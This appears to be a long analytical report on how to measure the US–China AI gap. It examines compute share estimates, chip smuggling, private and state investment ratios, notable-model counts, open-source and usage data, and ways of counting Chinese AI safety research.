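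The drop from 15% to 10% comes from numerical precision. An H100 doubles its speed when it moves from 16 to 8 bits, and the American clusters on the list gain about as much, but the Chinese clusters gain very little. The Chinese clusters have 190 EFLOPS at 16 bits but count as only 110,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.7 petaFLOP/s of 16-bit computing power per H100-equivalent. Either their chips have no faster 8-bit mode or the sources give only one speed. If the same ratio holds for the whole official total of 788 EFLOPS, that total is about 456,000 H100-equivalents, which gives the last row of the table.

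Dates matter because the world total grows quickly. The series rose by almost a third between March and June 2025. Chips also take time to reach a data centre and begin work, so if the official total counts only machines in operation, chips sold by March may be the fairer comparison.

The official total and the chip series also use different definitions. The official total may include machines that predate the series, since IDC already counted 155 EFLOPS in China at the end of 2021. It may also include chips from Chinese designers that the series omits. Either would make 6% too high as a share of the chips in the series.

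The remaining difference comes from unlisted systems, whose omission raises the 15% figure. In March 2025, the list included roughly 950,000 H100-equivalents outside China, about 11% of the chips sold there by then. A few months earlier, it covered about 20% of Chinese performance. The list misses a large part of American capacity, as it includes under 4% of Google's own chips and no identified Amazon clusters.

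Putting these rates into the correction formula, with c/d at about 1.8, reduces China's share from 15% to about 9%. Allowing for a three-month delay between sale and installation gives about 12%. If IDC's total for China is roughly right, these figures suggest that the distribution overstates China's share, although Pilz and colleagues call it broadly representative.

The official total and the cluster share, both given in Tao's article, should not be combined in one calculation. Dividing the official 788 EFLOPS by the 15% cluster share would give a world total of about 5,250 EFLOPS, or 5.3 million H100-equivalents, which is less than half the total in the chip series for that date.

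### Idle capacity

All four methods count existing equipment, whether or not anyone uses it. That matters in China because the central government has told local authorities to build moderately ahead of demand. More than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, with subsidies and other incentives. Tao adds that many of the western sites still concentrate on general-purpose computing and storage.

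Nobody can infer a utilisation rate from a building policy, but the effect of a difference in rates is easy to calculate. Suppose China has 6% of the world's computing capacity and uses 40% of it, while other countries use 60% of theirs. China would then do about 4% of the world's computing. Other countries have idle chips too, so a comparison that discounts Chinese capacity also needs a utilisation rate for them.

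New rules may create another kind of idle capacity. Government-supported data centres must use only domestic chips, and Tao reports that some projects under way have to replace their foreign chips. Cumulative sales figures still include the removed chips, whether they go to another Chinese user or sit in a warehouse.

### Smuggled chips

While Chinese firms were planning to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in western China, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Quartz. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national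 security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

His testimony does little to establish how much capacity was smuggled. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines two approaches and puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

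One estimate of smuggled computing power starts from chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. If half of the alleged chips arrived and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 564,000. With detection at 80% it would be 176,000, and at 10% it would be 1.4 million. Epoch AI considers all of these detection rates plausible, which is much of the reason its range is so wide.

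The other approach multiplies the estimated number of vendors in China by the volume each handles. It gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. The two medians are fairly close, but reporters see only some vendors and deals, so each approach needs a large adjustment for the unobserved ones.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appeared to hold 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips than it had imported. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the Justice Department is also investigating. Without Megaspeed, the alleged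 total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024, though perhaps as few as 10,000 or as many as several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its figure is lower than Epoch AI's mostly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips are Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models. Their chip counts are closer, at 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI.

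Direct documentary evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Such records show that the trade reaches public institutions but cannot establish its size.

Smuggled chips are already in the world total under another country, because Nvidia sold them to someone. A compiler should therefore move them to China without adding them to the total again. China's share before this change, just over 5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, is about 1.1 million. Adding 660,000 for smuggled chips raises the share to about 9%, and Epoch AI's range gives 7% to 13%. The customs-based estimate of about 10% falls within that range, although it covers a later period and may capture only part of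 the smuggling.

### Capacity rented abroad

A server that a Singaporean company runs in Malaysia for a Chinese customer is Malaysian by location, Singaporean by owner and Chinese by user. Epoch AI's figures for ownership and smuggling both leave out such rentals. US rules generally permit these rentals, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists.

Cloud providers do not publish how much computing power Chinese companies rent, if they track it at all, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a newsletter essay from May 2026. The essay estimates that the main American providers hold around 16 million H100-equivalents, some of which American AI laboratories rent. If Chinese customers rented 1% of this capacity, they would gain 160,000 H100-equivalents, about a seventh of what Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. At 5%, they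 would gain 800,000, more than the median estimate for smuggled computing power.

ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this capacity unless providers have to identify their customers. Until providers publish data, a comparison of national computing power should state whether it measures where the computing power is located, who owns it or who uses it. A comparison of use can give only a lower bound for China.

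| Estimate | Date | China's share | Includes smuggled chips? | Includes capacity rented abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed clusters (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 15% | Only where sources reveal them | No |
| Official total divided by chip sales | June 2025 | 6% | Unclear | No |
| Chip owners (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | No | No |
| Chip owners plus smuggling estimate | End of 2025 | 9% (7–13%) | Yes | No |
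| Customs and production (Epoch AI) | 2022 to 2026 | About 10% | Perhaps in part | No |

The fourth row, taken with its range, is the most defensible of these estimates of where chips were located at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's range of 9% to 24% overlaps with that range. The United States leads under all of these figures, since even 24% is only a third of the US share under the customs method.

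### Huawei's output and China's share in 2026

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, after official Nvidia exports stopped in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's 2026 output would be a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4% by computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million).

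A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processor parts from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled such parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stock in 2026. If domestic memory makers cannot replace those supplies, extrapolating from recent growth in chip numbers would overestimate future Chinese production.

China had roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Adding 880,000 in 2026 would increase that stock by half, but China's share of the world total could still fall. Nvidia's and Huawei's 2026 output would bring the world total to about 44 million, and China would have 6% of it unless it also obtained foreign chips. To keep its 9% share, China would need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia's output, bought legally or obtained in other ways. New chips from Google and Amazon would raise that requirement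 further. A compiler should publish both China's share and its stock in H100-equivalents, because the share could fall in 2026 while the stock grows quickly.

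## Comparing investment, models, open-source software and use

The United States has about seven times China's AI computing power on the customs-based estimate, but 23 times its private AI investment according to the AI Index. Part of that difference comes from how each country pays for AI. Common counts of notable models, open-source projects and AI users also have gaps in their Chinese data. Official Chinese figures might fill those gaps, but they often use looser definitions that skew the comparison in China's favor.

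### Private investment and the ratio of 23 to 1

Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Quid, which supplies the data, tracks private financing, such as venture capital rounds, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The figures exclude government-backed funding and companies' spending from their own profits.

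The United States and China both have companies that can fund AI from their other businesses, such as Google and Alibaba, which each released more than ten notable models in 2025. But some leading American developers are start-ups that depend on investors. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 was more than three times China's total for the year.

The ratio was also unusually high in 2025. Stanford HAI's growth rates imply that 2024 investment was about $110 billion in the United States and $9.4 billion in China, or 12 to 1. The ratio then doubled because American investment grew by 160%, while China's grew by 32%. From 2013 to 2025, investment totaled $757.3 billion in the United States and $131.8 billion in China, or 5.7 to 1.

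Government guidance funds are the best-documented part of what Quid leaves out. A Chinese government agency sets up a fund, usually as a partnership, and puts in money from taxes and land sales. State-owned companies and banks contribute the rest. The funds seek a profit but also serve industrial policy, and many have to invest locally. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced the investments of 1,863 such funds. Because 73% of the money went into other funds before it reached a company, the study followed the chain of shareholders through up to four layers. It found that $184 billion had reached 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

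That $184 billion covers more than two decades, so adding all of it to China's $12.4 billion for 2025 would be misleading. It would cut the ratio to about 1.5 to 1 by comparing many years of Chinese state money with one year of American private money. If most of the $184 billion was spent over ten years, the average is roughly $18.4 billion a year, and adding that to the $12.4 billion gives a ratio of about 9 to 1. The amount for 2025 could be higher or lower. Chinese governments have created fewer funds each year since 2019, but in March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other technologies.

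| Comparison | United States ($ billion) | China ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 to 1 |
| The same, plus an average year of guidance-fund money | 285.9 | 30.8 | 9 to 1 |
| Private investment, 2013–25 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 5.7 to 1 |
| The same, plus all guidance-fund money to 2023 | 757.3 | 315.8 | 2.4 to 1 |
| AI capital spending, 2025 | 420 | 84–98 | 4.3–5 to 1 |

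The two rows that include guidance funds may add too much state money. Beraja and colleagues identified 1.4 million AI firms by searching company registrations for keywords such as "big data" and "automation", and Quid's definition is probably narrower. Quid's data may also include some of the state money, because a state fund can join a private funding round and the reported size of the round may include its contribution. Firms that took both state and private money make up 52% of the state funds' portfolio. If 52% of the $184 billion went to those firms and Quid already records all of that money, only $88 billion remains to be added, and the long-run ratio is 3.4 to 1. But the guidance-fund data stops in 2023, so the 2013–25 row lacks more than two years of state investment.

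A fair comparison should also include American public money, but it makes little difference. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, which would raise the US-to-China ratio from 2.4:1 to about 2.5:1.

### Company capital spending

The figures in the last row of the table, for spending on data centres and equipment, are less certain. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported a Bank of America forecast that China's AI capital spending would reach $84–98 billion in 2025, with $56 billion from government and $24 billion from internet companies. For the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that major technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

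The forecast for Chinese internet companies looks low. Stocktwits' *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*, citing the Financial Times, puts capital spending by ByteDance alone at 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in 2025, though some of that may not have been for AI. Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet firms to invest more than $70 billion in 2026.

Estimates for American companies vary as well. UBS expected the "Big 4" technology companies to account for 58% of a world total of $360 billion in 2025, or $209 billion. That is half the Congressional Research Service's figure and would cut the ratio to between 2 and 2.5 to 1. Analysts must decide how much of a company's capital spending is for AI, and a comparison should use the same rule for both countries.

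Adding capital spending to private investment would be a mistake because it can count the same money twice. For example, a start-up may raise $10 billion and use it to rent computing power from a cloud company, which then uses the rent to buy chips. This double counting would happen more often in the United States, where start-ups raise so much.

A comparison can keep the 23 to 1 ratio if it labels the figure as one year of private financing. It should also show the 2013–25 ratio beside it, with and without guidance funds. The United States leads in all these versions, so the missing money mainly affects the size of its lead.

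### Notable models

The AI Index's counts of notable models for 2025, 50 American and 30 Chinese, depend on what Epoch AI chooses to list. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model on the list counts as notable if it meets any of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
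- the best performance at the time on a recognised benchmark or a comparable test
- historical significance, or similar importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

Another Epoch AI page sets the citation threshold at 1,000, so anyone trying to reproduce the count should ask which one the staff applied.

The cost criterion favours developers with a lot of computing power, and its threshold rises as the leading developers spend more. If the most expensive model cost $500 million to train, another model would have to cost at least $5 million to qualify this way. A good Chinese model trained for less would have to qualify through users, citations or test results. Epoch AI's staff find new models through news coverage, benchmarks and leading laboratories' announcements, and a less prominent model can take months to reach the list. Stanford HAI used a copy of the list from 12 February 2026,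 so its data may lack some models from late 2025.

Epoch AI considers the gaps in its coverage of Chinese models "limited when tracking frontier models". It bases this on a study of the ten models with the most training compute at any given time, inside and outside China. The judgement is reasonable for those models, since laboratories that train them usually want publicity. But the AI Index's count of 30 Chinese models extends well below the top ten, where gaps are more likely. For its own study, Epoch AI used a wider list without the notability test, because Chinese models had been less likely to pass it.

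Even so, only large gaps in the data would erase the American lead. If Epoch AI found 80% of China's notable models and all of America's, the true Chinese number would be 37 or 38. China would match the American count only if it had 50 notable models and Epoch AI had missed 20 of them.

How related models are counted could matter as much. OpenAI has 19 models in the 2025 count, more than any other organisation. When a family of models has several versions, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most computing power, but it can include others notable in their own right. A stricter rule would probably reduce the totals for companies that release many versions, such as OpenAI and Alibaba. Stanford HAI also credits a model to every country where one of its authors works, so a model with authors in different countries counts more than once.

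Chinese sources count far more models. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) attributes 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, or 40%, to China. China's internet regulator, the CAC, keeps a register of generative AI services, which listed 538 by the end of August 2025 (China Daily, 2025) and more than 700 by December (Xinhua, *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*, 2025).

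These registration numbers are closer to a count of products. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found that Alibaba had 66 registrations and DeepSeek only three, although DeepSeek is one of China's best-known developers. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* reported that 109 of the 201 models registered in Beijing were adaptations of models already on the register. The United States has no matching register, so comparing the Chinese total with a hand-picked list of American models would greatly overstate China's relative output.

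To compare the two countries fairly, someone compiling the data could list every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute and have Chinese-speaking researchers look for missing ones. The Chinese register would help, since it supplies names to check.

### GitHub, Gitee and Hugging Face

China has 11.0% of the roughly 207,000 AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars, and the United States has 31.7%, but this count excludes projects hosted only on Gitee or GitCode. If GitHub hosts half of China's comparable projects and all of every other country's, China's true share is 19.8% and the American share is 28.6%. The two countries' shares would be equal if GitHub hosted 35% of China's projects.

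Without data from the Chinese sites, nobody can tell which of these cases is closest to the truth. Adding every Gitee project to the GitHub total would count many projects twice, because many developers keep copies on both sites. Ten stars on a smaller site may also represent a different level of interest than ten stars on GitHub. Researchers could take a random sample of AI projects from Gitee and GitCode, look for each one on GitHub, and use the fraction found there to estimate GitHub's coverage.

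China's projects on GitHub attract slightly more interest than average. They make up 11% of projects but have 13% of stars (9.0 million of about 70 million). This may be because Chinese developers put a project on GitHub when they hope for foreign users and keep routine work on domestic sites. If so, GitHub data would omit a larger share of China's total activity than of its influential projects.

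Stanford HAI now uses profile locations to place users in China and Hong Kong, but it still uses internet addresses for every other country. A programmer in Shenzhen who leaves the profile location blank and connects through a Japanese VPN may therefore be counted as being in Japan. Because the method changed, anyone comparing editions should recalculate the older figures by the new method or use only the series in the latest edition.

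Download data from Hugging Face, an American site where developers share AI models and datasets, misses downloads from Chinese platforms such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Stanford HAI's dataset covers the site's 200 most popular models each week, which account for 49.6% of its downloads after cleaning. It assigns each download to the country of the model's developer, so an American who downloads an Alibaba model adds to China's share. The data can therefore show how popular Chinese models are abroad.

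Suppose a Chinese model has 10 million downloads on Hugging Face and 5 million on ModelScope, while an American model has 12 million and 1 million. The American model leads on Hugging Face, but the Chinese one leads overall, by 15 million to 13 million.

Copies can also hide where a model came from. Users often upload compressed or adapted versions of other developers' models, and the data may list these under "unaffiliated user" instead of a country. This affects both American and Chinese models, and tracing each copy back to the original would correct it. Filling the gap in download data from inside China would still require ModelScope's own records.

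### Who counts as an AI user

AI companies' usage reports cover only their own customers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China, so their reports can include people in China only if they get around the restrictions. Computer and mathematical tasks make up close to 40% of Claude use in Anthropic's data, but that figure cannot show what people in China do with DeepSeek or other domestic services.

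China's absence can also affect other countries' scores. Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 5% of the use and 4% of the world's working-age people scores 1.25. China has about a fifth of the world's working-age people, so removing it from the population total raises that country's population share to 5% and lowers its score to 1.0. The order of countries stays the same, but some that looked above average no longer do.

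Microsoft tries to estimate use of all generative AI products. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as someone aged 15 to 64 who used such a product during the period. Microsoft starts with anonymous activity data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. The estimates do not come from asking people, although Stanford HAI calls them "survey-based".

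| Source | What it counts | Main problem for China |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage index | Use of Claude, relative to population | No service in China |
| Microsoft | Estimated people aged 15–64 who used any generative AI product | Limited data from parts of China |
| CAC | Registrations with approved services | One person can register several times |
| McKinsey's company survey | Organisations that report using AI in at least one business function | Combines the mainland with Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau |

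Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 26.3% in the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* converts these rates to 150.4 million people in China and 57.9 million in the United States. By these estimates, China had 2.6 times as many users despite its lower rate of use.

The Chinese estimate is less certain than the American one. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that relying only on Microsoft's data may introduce bias. It reports a sharp rise in use after DeepSeek's launch in early 2025, so the method detects some use of Chinese products. That does not show how well the method works inside China.

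China's official figure is much higher. Cui (2025), a China Daily report on a CAC document, gives more than 600 million "registered uses" of generative AI services by December 2024. The phrase probably means registered users, but a total across 302 services is likely to count some people several times and include inactive accounts. The total would match Microsoft's estimate of 150 million people if users averaged four accounts each. If they averaged fewer than about 2.3, China's rate of use would be higher than Microsoft's figure for the United States.

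That still would not prove that China leads per person, because Microsoft's figure for the United States may be too low. Stanford HAI cites a survey in which 56% of American adults used generative AI by early 2026, while Microsoft's estimate for the first quarter of that year is 31.3%. The age groups and questions differ, but the gap is too large to ignore. Comparing a Chinese survey with Microsoft's American estimate could make China look well ahead merely because the methods differ.

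The best match for an American survey is a Chinese survey that asks people about their own use. The natural place to look for one is the China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that surveys internet use. A compiler should check that both surveys cover the same age range, define "use" the same way (ever or recently), and report percentages of the same group (all residents or only internet users). If they don't, Microsoft's figures can be used instead, since they apply one definition to both countries, as long as the Chinese estimate carries a warning about coverage.

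## Counting Chinese AI safety research

Counts of China's AI safety research vary widely. Stanford HAI counted 812 Chinese "responsible AI" papers at six conferences in 2025. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, counted about 36 papers on frontier AI safety in June 2025, or roughly 430 a year at that rate, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The two counts use different definitions, and neither includes the standards, official reports and test results that Chinese institutions also publish.

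### What counts as a safety paper

Frontier safety research deals with dangers from the most capable models, such as helping someone build a weapon or acting outside human control. Broader definitions of AI safety research also include work on biased decisions, privacy, and ways to explain a system's answers.

| Count | What it includes | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, "AI safety" | Robustness, badly specified goals, unwanted bias, explainability, alignment with human values | Papers in its corpus with an English title or abstract |
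| Stanford HAI, "responsible AI" | Fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, security and safety | Six conferences |
| Concordia AI, "frontier AI safety" | Technical work on risks from advanced models, such as misuse in biology and chemistry | Chinese research only |

ETO and Stanford HAI would count a paper on racial bias in hiring software, but Concordia AI probably would not. A paper on making a language model forget how to produce a toxin would fit Concordia AI's definition. Stanford HAI would probably find it through "machine unlearning", one of its privacy keywords, so the paper might raise Stanford HAI's total for privacy but not for safety.

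Translation adds to the ambiguity, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In *ChinAI #343*, Ding translates the title of one official study as "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". Someone searching English translations for "AI safety" will miss such a study if the translator chose "security".

Chinese institutions also use "safety" to mean control of content. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of China's equivalents to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes safety tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry. The tests cover gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". In its *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, the advocacy group Human Rights in China cites research that found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly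 include political requirements.

Counting everything labelled *anquan* as safety research will include some political censorship, but excluding all work on content will leave out studies of violent material that Western researchers would also call safety work. Giving content control its own category avoids both errors.

### ETO's safety classifier

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules for labelling papers automatically, 69 of which match particular words, patterns or dates. ETO applied the rules to these papers and to 15,000 other AI papers, and used the labels to train a safety classifier. ETO counts a paper as AI safety research if both this classifier and its general AI classifier select it.

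The classifier has a precision of 73.1%, so about 73 of every 100 papers it accepts are about safety by ETO's definition. Its recall is 79.8%, so it finds about 80 of every 100 safety papers. In a total count, the wrongly accepted papers partly offset the missed ones. If the classifier accepts 1,000 papers, about 731 are safety papers, and the true number is 731 ÷ 0.798, or about 916, which makes the count about 9% too high.

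Human readers also disagree about which papers count as AI safety research. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the papers, the two sets of labels matched for only 75% of them. Much of the classifier's error may therefore come from the subject's vague boundaries, which better software would not fix.

A country's share is accurate only if the classifier works equally well on papers from every country, and ETO doesn't report separate precision or recall for Chinese papers. The classifier's word-matching rules are in English, so it may be more likely to miss papers that use unusual English terms. Papers without an English title or abstract are excluded before classification, and many Chinese journals are missing from ETO's sources.

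These losses multiply. Suppose China produces 30% of the world's safety papers, but the corpus has English text for only 60% of them, compared with all papers from elsewhere. Suppose the classifier then finds 60% of the Chinese papers that have English text and 80% of the papers from elsewhere. China's coverage relative to other countries is 0.6 × (0.6 ÷ 0.8) = 0.45, and its measured share is 16%.

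ETO's documentation does not state China's share of safety papers and advises "particular caution" with data on Chinese organisations. Anyone who calculates that share from ETO's data should describe it as a share of papers with English text and assume it is probably too low.

### The reversal at six conferences

Stanford HAI searches the papers of six conferences for keywords. Four (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) cover AI in general, while AIES and FAccT specialise in its ethics and social effects. Staff check the papers found through ambiguous words such as "bias", and a language model checks the rest using their titles and abstracts.

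| Responsible AI papers | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 1,278 | 1,521 | +19% |
| China | 322 | 812 | +152% |
| United States | 788 | 394 | −50% |

Stanford HAI calls the reversal "sharp" but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications. That lead cannot explain the timing, because China already published far more AI papers than the United States in 2024, when it had fewer than half as many responsible AI papers.

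The ten largest national counts for 2025 add up to 1,811, so joint papers count for more than one country. If each paper counts once per country, the share with an author in China rose from 25% to 53% in a year, while the share with an American author fell from 62% to 26%.

Real growth could explain much of China's rise. Concordia AI's count of frontier safety papers grew by a similar factor, from nearly 15 a month in the six months to spring 2024 to about 36 in June 2025. The American fall is harder to explain as a real change. SuanNi's figures for ICLR 2026 imply about 1.3 Chinese papers for every American one across all subjects. In responsible AI, the ratio of Chinese to American papers went from 0.4 in 2024 to 2.1 in 2025, so American researchers would have had to switch within a year from devoting a larger share of their papers to the subject than Chinese researchers did to devoting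 a smaller share.

A change of venue could explain only part of the fall in American papers. Stanford HAI used the same six conferences in both years, but the share of AAAI papers on responsible AI dropped from about 13% to 8%. If AAAI had accepted 3,000 papers each year, that would be 150 fewer papers on responsible AI. Even if all 150 had an American author, 244 of the 394 missing American papers would remain unexplained.

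A change in topics also seems unlikely to be the cause. All four topics grew, by 13% to 33%, so Stanford HAI cannot simply have dropped a topic that Americans specialise in.

The remaining possible explanation is how countries were assigned, and Stanford HAI's appendix gives no rule for this. Accidentally swapping the American and Chinese labels would produce a similar pattern. If the 2025 labels were switched back, the American count would rise from 788 to 812 (3%) and the Chinese count from 322 to 394 (22%), in a year when the total grew by 19%.

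This does not prove a mistake, and the growth in Concordia AI's count is some evidence against one. But someone could easily check by drawing 100 of the 2025 papers at random and reading the affiliations printed on them. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to tell whether 53% or 26% of the papers have an author in China. Until someone does this, a comparison should not use the reversal as evidence that China has overtaken the United States in safety research.

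Language affects this count less than ETO's because these conferences publish in English, but the count misses work published elsewhere. Stanford HAI again lists Hong Kong separately, with 98 papers in 2025. The NeurIPS dispute may also distort the figures for 2026.

### Concordia AI's counts

Concordia AI has tracked Chinese work on frontier risks through several editions of its report *State of AI Safety in China*. Wagner and Lindblad announced the 2026 edition and a companion website on 14 July in the organisation's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

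| Period | Frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15, on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The number almost quadrupled in two years, but the last two figures are for single months. If papers appeared independently at a steady rate, chance would often move a monthly count of 57 to between about 42 and 72, and a count of 36 to between about 24 and 48. Conference deadlines could cause larger swings. So the growth since 2024 is clear, but the growth since June 2025 is less certain.

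Concordia AI counts only Chinese work, so calculating China's share of the world's frontier safety research would require applying the same selection rule to papers from other countries. Concordia AI also works in the field it measures, which helps it find relevant papers but gives it a stake in how the field looks. Publishing the full list of papers with each count would let outsiders judge its choices.

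In 2024, 11 key research groups wrote a substantial portion of Chinese AI safety papers, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The groups are concentrated at universities, and EconoTimes notes that broad donation figures do not show how much money reaches independent researchers. A paper count is therefore weak evidence of how many people work on safety full time or how secure their funding is.

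The topics have changed as models have improved. The 2024 report found growing work on removing dangerous knowledge from language models, on their misuse in biology and chemistry, and on tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". In early 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* highlighted papers on superalignment, which means keeping AI systems under human control once they are more capable than people. *AI Safety in China #23* added studies of safer protein-design models and of the risk that AI agents copy themselves. A later issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, covered papers on agent security and on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts compute.

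A compiler could also use Concordia AI's list to test the Western databases, by looking up each of the 57 papers from April 2026 in OpenAlex and checking whether it has a country and a safety label. If 50 were present but only 35 had both, OpenAlex would hold 88% of the papers, but a count of safety research by country would include only 61%. Chinese authors in this field probably publish much of their work in English, so coverage may be better than for Chinese AI papers in general.

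### Standards, official reports and tests

Paper counts omit technical standards, which can affect how companies across China build their products. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report on AI agents from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The report sets out 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. TC260 also publishes a general framework for governing AI safety, and Wagner covered its third version in September 2026. A count of conference papers would miss both documents, and a journal database probably would too.

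Official institutes also publish research and test models. CAICT issued a report on AI safety in 2025, and Ding translated its main points. CAICT has since invited Chinese companies to register for a first round of assessments in 2026, *ChinAI #351* reports. A major state-affiliated think tank separately tested models that write code and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

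Some safety work is software, which publication indexes don't count, even though a patch may protect more users than a paper. After the autonomous agent OpenClaw became a national security concern in China, the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for auditing its security. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. *AI Safety in China #26* lists this work alongside a security framework by Tsinghua University and the technology company Ant Group.

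Company documents provide less evidence. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. The finding suggests that searching company websites would add few test results to an estimate of published research, although technical reports may still describe safety methods.

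China's official risk frameworks, government tests and company safety reports need a separate count from papers, because a 90-page standards report shouldn't count the same as an eight-page conference paper. A fair comparison must also include the same types of document from other countries, such as the United States, which has all three. Adding only the Chinese ones to a count of papers would turn an undercount of China's research into an overcount.

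One official report can also appear several times. CAICT might publish a Chinese original, a summary on its website and a later edition, while outsiders publish translations. A compiler should record the issuing body, date and original title, and count translations as copies.

### Citations in the International AI Safety Report

Citations are another way to see how much Chinese safety research reaches readers abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks by experts from many countries, is a good place to look. Its contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an organisation that follows Chinese work closely. Her inclusion is weak evidence of how much Chinese research the report cites, however, because a contributor may work on a chapter that needs few Chinese sources.

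Two useful measures of the report's citations are the share of references with an author at a Chinese institution and the share written in Chinese. If 30 references in a random sample of 300 had such an author, the first share would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. If none of the 300 were in Chinese, the true share of Chinese-language references would probably be below 1%. Together, these results would mean that the report cites Chinese research when it appears in English but seldom cites Chinese standards or official reports.

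A low share of Chinese papers among the report's citations would still need a baseline. The writers choose sources for their relevance to particular risks, so China's share of all AI papers is the wrong baseline. A better test would be to match each paper on Concordia AI's list of frontier safety papers with a non-Chinese paper on the same topic from the same month, then compare how often the report cites each group.

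### Volume and work on severe risks

A country can publish many safety papers without doing much work on severe risks. Only 641 of the 1,521 papers Stanford HAI counted for 2025 fall under security and safety, and its security keywords include "fraud detection" and "forensic analysis". Suppose one country has 800 responsible AI papers, of which 10% concern severe risks, and another has 400, of which 30% do. The second country has more papers on severe risks, 120 compared with 80, despite having half as many responsible AI papers.

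Some Chinese official documents support the view that these risks get limited attention. In a broad safety report, the state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of human control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China #23* notes that new guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

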